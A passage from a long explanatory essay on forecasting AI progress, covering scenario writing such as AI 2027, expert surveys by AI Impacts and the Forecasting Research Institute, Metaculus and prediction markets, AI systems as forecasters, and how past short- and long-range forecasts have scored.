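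Detailed scenarios also give numbers, which let readers find mistakes that a general argument would hide. A reader of Plan A noticed a footnote which had the world economy growing by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. The writers presumably meant 200-fold, which would still require growth of about 70% a year for ten years. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's new data centres can train an AI system with 10²⁸ FLOP, described as a thousand times more than GPT-4. The scenario's own figure for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the correct multiple is about 500. Neither mistake affects the story much.

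Working through the details can also lead the writers to new conclusions. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says he came to think that open-source AI might matter little during a fast takeoff. The scenario assumes that the best open systems are a year or two behind the leading companies, and that the takeoff lasts about as long. But on Epoch AI's capability index, three leading open-weight systems were only one to seven months behind closed systems when they came out. If the gap stays at six months and the takeoff lasts a year, open systems could matter well before it ends. The gap might widen, though, if companies stopped releasing their best systems and used them to speed up research instead.

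### The probability of a whole story

A story can seem convincing because each step is likely, even when the whole story is unlikely. If it has ten independent steps with an 85% chance each, the chance that all ten happen is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

However, the steps in a story are rarely independent. In AI 2027, China's theft reduces OpenBrain's lead, and the smaller lead makes the committee more reluctant to slow down. Steps can also share a cause. Suppose AI progress has a 70% chance of being fast and a 30% chance of being slow, and each step has a 97% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 57% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 85% chance overall (0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 57%), but the chance of all ten is now 52%, because they tend to happen or fail together. Dependence can also make a story less likely. A theft might frighten the government into taking control of the company,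 which would prevent later steps.

If the 85% is the chance of each step *given everything that has already happened in the story*, it already accounts for the connections between steps, and multiplying gives the right answer of 20%. Writers who work forward one period at a time estimate this kind of chance, so they can't cite those connections to raise the overall chance.

A scenario that follows the most likely outcome at every step ends up unusually calm. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over three years is 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶). Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably contains too few surprises for this reason, but adding more would have given critics more individually unlikely events to attack.

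A story also doesn't show which details the writers are sure of, or which ones matter to the outcome. The AI Futures Project points out that nobody can gracefully write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". It put such information in footnotes and expandable boxes, which many readers probably skip.

### Do vivid stories persuade too well?

Lunt argues that AI 2027 makes guesses look like research. In its takeoff forecast, for example, the team assigned probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30% to four ways AI might get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Lunt suspects that these are all close to 25% because the forecasters had little idea which was right. The 193 pages of supporting material, with their graphs and citations, make the result look much more precise than it is. Lunt compares this to someone who claims to be highly uncertain about when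 they will die but predicts it to the second. Lunt thinks more disclaimers wouldn't help, because the document's form would still suggest precision.

Psychology gives some support to this worry. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the *simulation heuristic*, people's tendency to think an event is more likely if they can easily imagine it. Writers are also at risk, since working out a story in detail can make them more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes *anchoring*, in which someone's first estimate becomes the basis for all their later ones, and says it is more likely when planners use a single scenario. AI 2027 has two endings, but they share dates until late 2027. Its readers included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios, so any such bias could affect policy.

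Kokotajlo defended the scenario in an interview with jasmi.news. He said most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly, whereas his team wrote down their best guess about what would happen and only then asked Alexander to make it more entertaining. This answers the charge that they chose events for dramatic effect, but not Lunt's criticism, because readers can still put too much trust in an honest guess.

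Lifland conceded more, agreeing that the forecasts involved "a ton of guesswork" and that their summaries should have had a stronger disclaimer. The team had not expected so many readers and had put much of its effort into attracting them. But he considered the forecasts some of the best available in the absence of good data. He thought many readers had taken the scenario too seriously and many others not seriously enough. The confusion about the year shows that at least some readers came away with a more definite forecast than the team had made.

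Lunt also fears that if nothing like the story has happened by 2028, the public will stop listening to warnings about AI. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern and said the group hoped to do better, in part by setting its next scenarios further in the future. Plan A is set further in the future, but it is harder to test because if governments ignore its advice, later events can't show whether the plan would have worked.

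## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Surveys and forecasting platforms collect forecasts from many people and combine them into one date or probability, whereas modellers and scenario writers choose many of their own numbers. The result depends on who answers, how the organisers word the question and how they combine the answers.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The team emailed every researcher they could find who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The emails reached about 18,500 people, and 2,778 (15%) answered. The team offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment brought in more replies. According to AI Impacts'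 *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be more likely than others to respond.

The main question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also had to consider what would be feasible rather than what companies would adopt.

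Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person's answers gave three points on a curve. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, which starts at the present and has a long right tail, to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

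The 50% point was 17 years away for respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for those given fixed years. The team assigned the formats at random, so the difference must come almost entirely from how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the 2047 date is partly a result of that choice.

### Every task or every occupation

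Another change of wording moved the 50% date much further, to 2116. Some respondents estimated when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called full automation of labour. The definition was otherwise almost the same, including the instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption.

Occupations are made up of tasks, yet the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations appears in every survey round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round.

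| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The questions differed in other ways too. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the jobs that are hardest to automate may well give a later date. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the examples for some respondents. People may also have ignored the instruction about adoption, or thought of physical work only when they read "occupation".

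A forecaster could quote either 2047 or 2116 from the survey and accurately report what researchers answered. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead. For tasks and occupations combined, it suggests reporting a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio reports that about 10% of the people invited replied (2,052 of 19,874). The analysis covers 1,580 of those respondents, after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

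In 2016, researchers thought machines that could do every task were 45 years away. By 2024, they thought 18 years. Only eight years had passed, so the predicted date had moved 19 years earlier. Thirteen of those 19 years came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Over the same period, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers may have learned something that mattered mainly for the hardest tasks. It seems at least as likely that few of them had a firm basis for their more distant forecast, so a year of surprising news could change it a lot.

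The new survey was also out of date by the time it was published. Its respondents had not seen GPT-5 or any later system, so its 2042 estimate is little evidence of how researchers reacted to the progress of 2025 and 2026.

### Who answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate researchers' concern and perhaps make them seem to expect powerful AI sooner than they do.

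AI Impacts replies that only around 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering, and that 95% of those who answer at least one reach the end. These figures limit the bias from people like Dietterich, but are less informative about the much larger group who never opened the survey.

Having too few responses from other groups probably makes the date too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years sooner than the other respondents did, but they were only 84% as likely as average to respond. According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts uses to find participants. The leaders of those companies are among the people with the earliest forecasts. 80,000 Hours reports that in January 2025 they gave a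 25% chance of AGI by 2026, though without clearly defining AGI.

Self-selection can change the result more than any of this. Volunteers who forecast AI progress for 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That milestone leaves out physical work, which explains part of the 12-year difference from AI Impacts' 2042, but people who volunteer to forecast AI are also likely to expect a lot from it.

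### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and about 60 superforecasters, who earned that name in forecasting tournaments. In a tournament, people give probabilities for many near-term events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. About 1,400 members of the public also answer the panel's questions.

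Surveying the same people repeatedly makes changes over time easier to interpret, because a change in who answered can't explain them. When the institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, it compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with their answers from nine months earlier. Both groups expected a larger impact than before, and the superforecasters' answers had shifted almost twice as much as the experts'.

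The Forecasting Research Institute asked its AGI question in April and May 2026. The question requires AI to meet the panel's standard in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that fell short in one would not count. The institute's article also contains a looser summary, which refers to beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so someone who read only the summary would be forecasting a different milestone.

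The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 under the same assumption.

Without the condition, a panelist who gave the median expert's answers would reach a 50% chance in about 2057, seven years after the date in the headline.

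In some ways the institute's milestone is easier than AI Impacts'. It excludes physical work, covers only 90% of tasks in each job and lets AI cost five times as much as a person. The panel also answered 16 months later, after much progress in AI, yet it forecasts a later date than the AI Impacts survey. The requirement that most panelists *recognise* AGI could explain part of the difference, as could the panel's inclusion of economists and policy researchers alongside AI researchers.

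The institute can resolve a question that has no agreed test by asking what panelists will agree on, but the answers are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, it asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a probability. It later corrected the wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will and otherwise no one will.

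*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticises the same question because even the slowest of its three scenarios describes something close to AGI by the end of 2030. A panelist who expected much less progress would still have had to choose that scenario, so we can't tell from the support for it how many people agree with it.

### How Metaculus turns forecasts into a date

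Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their forecast at any time. Each question has written criteria, which the site's staff apply to resolve it. When the answer is a date, forecasters enter a probability distribution over possible dates. The site combines these into a community prediction by taking a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

This median can move even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five forecasters expect a milestone in 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2055. With equal weights, the median is 2034. If the two who expect the latest dates stop updating, and their forecasts each fall to a fifth of their original weight, the median moves to 2031. A change in who is active on the site could have the same effect. People who are excited or alarmed by AI news may be quicker to join and update than people who think nothing much has happened.

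Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions. The one about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass several tests, including a mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The other has harder tests, including assembling a model car from instructions. Both replace a vague idea with something staff can check, but the tests can fail to measure what matters. A company might have little reason to test its best system on an Atari game, so the question could stay open long after AI could pass. Someone could also meet the criteria in a way the question's author never intended. Astral Codex Ten complains that users of prediction markets and Metaculus have to contend with this kind of gaming.

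### What a median hides

Averaging forecasts can produce a date that nobody expects. Suppose half of a group expects AGI around 2035 and the other half around 2085. The first half puts the probability of AGI by 2060 at 95%, and the second half puts it at 5%. The average is 50%, so the group's median date is 2060.

A survey's result also depends on how the answers are combined. If five people give a 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90% chance of AGI by 2040, their median is 20% and their mean is 37%. AI Impacts averages people's curves, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median answer, so their results would differ somewhat even if they asked the same people the same question.

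Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the spread in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Asking more experts would give a more precise estimate of the median but would not reduce either source of spread.

AI researchers may not notice how much they disagree about timelines. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, individual forecasts of when machines would be able to do every task varied widely, but only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher on this question.

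### Weak incentives on distant questions

AI Impacts pays respondents $50 for about 15 minutes' work, whether or not their forecasts turn out to be right. This is enough to get an honest opinion but probably not a careful calculation. In 2023, 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, although a milestone cannot be less likely to have happened by 2043 than by 2033. Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

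Betting gives people a reason to be careful, but the incentive is weaker when the payout is further away. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents at the end of 2026 and pays $1 at the end of 2050 if AGI has arrived. Even a trader who is certain that it will pay can earn only 3.9% a year, which she might get from a government bond without any risk. She has no reason to buy, so the price stays at 40 cents and doesn't reflect what she knows. The bet is even less attractive if she thinks AGI could make money worthless. Metaculus forecasters compete mainly for scores and rankings, but they may have to wait just as long to receive them.

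Feedback is slow for the same reason. Tournaments identify people who are good at predicting current events over months or a few years. 80,000 Hours points out that this skill may not carry over to a distant event unlike anything before it.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become very good at ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Astral Codex Ten reports that they now match or beat the top humans on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark and in the Metaculus Cup tournament. The best are specialised products from start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, and general systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, so a system of similar accuracy could answer far more questions for the same money.

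Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's summary of a panel survey made superforecasters sound more confident that AI would beat them than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but its complaint concerns what people expected early in 2026 and doesn't contradict the later results.

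AI systems that do well on ordinary questions may still be unable to make the forecasts this field needs. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the chance of an outcome. Experts there expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters.

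Conditional and causal forecasts are hard to check because we see only one version of history. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can then compare those frequencies with an AI system's forecasts. The game is much simpler than the world, but it may show how much less accurate AI systems are on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones.

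Both AI systems and the best human forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. A good forecaster usually starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts a little, which may work badly in a field that changes this quickly. Telling an AI system to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't help much. According to the institute's experts, the system raises its estimates for everything related to AI without working out what those views would imply.

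Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test. Researchers could wait 25 years for the answers, or they could try to train an AI system only on text from before some past date and have it forecast what happened next. That system would have to be as capable as today's systems.

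## How well short-range forecasts of AI progress have scored

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2050 yet, but many forecasts of AI progress one to four years ahead have resolved. Most of these are about benchmark scores, and a few are about revenue, risks or public opinion.

### The MATH surprise

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

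| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell far into the tails of the forecasters' distributions.

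Bad luck explains part of the miss on MATH. Google published Minerva's 50.3% result on the day the question resolved, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecast look much better. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit had kept the MMLU result outside his 90% interval, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety could use any distribution, yet it gave only about a 25% chance to a MATH score above 50.3% in *2026*.

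AI researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected a score above 50% on MATH by 2025, and someone told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond AI. A reader of his review suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a language test, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A low score on a new benchmark may only mean that few teams have worked on it yet.

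In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH record reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer but missed badly on MMLU again. Their median in July was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the methods of two existing systems would already give 74.2%. The final result was 86.4%, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*.

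Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH happened, but he had forgotten that larger AI systems usually train on more data.

### Experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on AI, climate and other subjects made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results.

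| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad result surprised both groups most. On that question alone, the experts' Brier score would be 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

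The experts' lead over the superforecasters on MATH may have come partly from some experts having seen Minerva's result before they answered. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, which Steinhardt attributes to their failure to foresee that result. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round but remained below the experts.

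Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. If experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, the AI experts may have done well because AI happened to progress quickly rather than because they understood it better.

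Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores can change much faster. In Steinhardt's contest, a forecast of no change on MATH would have been 43 points too low after one year.

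### The forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. It recruited them mainly through X and its monthly newsletter, and 421 replied. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

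| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B |
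| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises to medium | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| Its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level rises to high | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| Its autonomy risk level rises to medium | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| Its persuasion risk level rises to high | Medium | 40% likely | No result |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

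Respondents made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, where they underestimated scores. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from past scores. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest that their AI systems were good at cyberattacks. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew that companies were working to raise scores on that benchmark in particular.

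The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. OpenAI announced o3's score while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so the overall median was almost exactly right partly because the two errors cancelled out. The starting value of 24% for o3 was also misleading, because it came from OpenAI's own testing, while the outcome came from Epoch's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

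Some of the other outcomes are uncertain too. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro's attempts at five of the seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Epoch first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. OSWorld's makers had also changed most of its tasks in July, so the starting and final scores come from different tests.

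Respondents could add ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, so respondents had a reasonable idea of how wrong they might be. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained it.

### Larger errors outside the benchmarks

The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. By this calculation, the outdated figure explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because respondents underestimated growth. Revenue rose almost fivefold in 2025, while many respondents had expected it to double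 or triple.

Some respondents may have predicted total revenue for 2025 instead of the annualized rate at the end of the year, but Epoch doubts that many did. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine explicitly used annualized revenue and only two clearly used full-year revenue.

The median forecasts of risk scored slightly worse than answering 50% every time, with an average Brier score of 0.26 rather than 0.25 on the three questions that resolved. Respondents were furthest off on chemical, biological and nuclear risk. Many argued that AI was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered AI that gives meaningful help to someone with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition. OpenAI rates its own AI systems, so respondents had to predict the company's judgement as well as its technology.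 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, so that question could not be resolved.

Respondents overestimated public concern. A few expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, because they thought job losses or safety worries would get much more attention. Epoch suggests that forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse partly because forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from.

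### Does a good record support a forecaster's date for AGI?

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. Those who expected them later did slightly better on the benchmark questions, with a mean score of 0.059 against −0.014. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard where scores range from about −6 to 2, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

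The median respondent was about right on benchmarks, but AI Futures Project pointed out that this doesn't show AI was on track for the median date of 2030. People with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates too. Benchmark results can favour an early date only if the people who expect it gave those results a clearly higher probability than everyone else did.

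Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in the 2022 tournament who were more accurate on the short-range questions did not give consistently higher or lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2100. A forecaster's record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is therefore a weak reason to prefer their long-range forecasts.

However, 90% of AI Digest's respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so the comparison was mostly between people who expected them in the 2020s and people who expected them in the 2030s. It doesn't show how well people who expect AGI in 2070 would have predicted the benchmarks.

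### Forecasts for 2026 so far

AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026. Its questions are about the end of the year, so final scores are not yet available. Other forecasts for 2026 have already turned out too low.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted future scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast for 2030 therefore came true almost five years early. A reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than the previous four best AI systems had solved between them. A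 score of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so the forecast for 2026 was about three problems too low.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute puts its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median with more than seven months of the year left. Naam gives four hours for the same system, which is above all three medians.

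The panel also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. Even if it doubled only every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper, it would reach eight hours about ten months later. The experts' date therefore implied a sharp slowdown from that trend. The question is still open.

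Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, underestimated time horizons too. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says this already seemed clearly too low by early March. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was then about 12 hours, so she was judging the pace of progress, not a final result. The horizon of about a working week reported in November would be well above her median.

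### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress in more than one study. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months after his 2025 article for 80,000 Hours on whether AGI would arrive by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

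Jessica Taylor reached almost the opposite conclusion in *2025 in AI predictions*. She collected public predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which she marked as false. Someone else predicted a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best score she found was 37.2%. Taylor notes that people who expect impressive AI are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future.

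The two findings are compatible. If a company leader predicts that something will happen within six months and it takes fifteen, Taylor would mark the prediction as false, while Todd would count it as a little too optimistic. Most of Taylor's predictions also came from people who chose to make a public claim, whereas survey organisers ask everyone the same questions.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined earlier forecasts on 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, and found no overall bias towards predicting too much or too little progress. But the forecasts that were too high were often far too high. Prieto reports that results below the median forecast were more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. With good calibration, only a fifth of them would have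 been below the 10th percentile.

Short-range forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions, depending partly on the measure. Forecasters underestimated revenue and progress on mathematics, exams and cybersecurity tasks. They overestimated public concern about technology and progress on recognising altered images. AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025 were also too fast overall. Moving every prediction earlier would therefore have improved some of these forecasts and made others worse.

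It is hard to tell whether forecasters have improved since 2022. AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmark results in 2025 much better than Hypermind's forecasters had in 2021, but the two groups were different people, and many of AI Digest's respondents worked in AI. The expert panel's forecasts were still far too low at the end of 2025. Superforecasters may have changed more. In the 2022 tournament they expected less AI progress than the experts did, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to reach the eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did.

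### Few questions and disputed answers

Most of these comparisons depend on only a few results, which are related. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But better language-based AI systems drove all four. If a single surge in progress made them all likely, the evidence is closer to one surprise, which favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. Hundreds more respondents would make the group medians more precise but would not add independent results.

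The same applies to the 80% ranges in AI Digest's survey. More than a hundred people gave a range for revenue, but they were all predicting the same number. If the companies had grown more slowly that year, most of the ranges that missed could have been right.

People can also disagree about whether a result counts. Soon after the June 2023 deadline for MATH, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could run code, almost 15 points above the official record. The contest's organisers had meant to exclude calculators, because a program can solve some problems by trying a thousand possible answers. In the comments on *AI forecasting two years in*, a reader objected that the Metaculus question didn't rule the result out. Cotra first thought that AI had disproved her prediction that it would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, but then found the case more ambiguous.

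METR's changes to its task suite could also cause a dispute over AI Digest's 2026 survey. One question asks how quickly time horizons are doubling at the end of the year, and people can bet on the same question in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* Traders gave a 17% chance to a doubling time between 3.5 and 4 months, a range that includes the 3.6 months reported in November. But the rules allow an updated suite only if it is a clear successor, with tasks about as difficult as the old ones at the same length. Whoever resolves the question will have to decide whether the tasks METR added in November are comparable.

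## How long-range predictions and scenarios have held up

Forecasts made ten or more years ahead are harder to score than short-range ones. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from the track record of past forecasting exercises. Forecasters had often worded their claims too vaguely to check, and few had said how confident they were. He also usually had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so a correct one might have been easy to make.

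Until AGI arrives, we can check a forecaster's predictions about the years before it, compare the forecast with others' expectations at the time, or measure how fast events are unfolding relative to the pace the forecaster predicted. These methods test only the early part of a forecast, and the later part may depend on different things.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

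Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 dates from experts and 33 from other people, and the two groups' predictions were similar. Among the experts, 21 (34%) expected AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 (39%) of the others. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing. They found this plausible because experts judge best when they get quick feedback, which people who predict AGI don't get. They also tested and rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, finding that only 12 of 55 dates were within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

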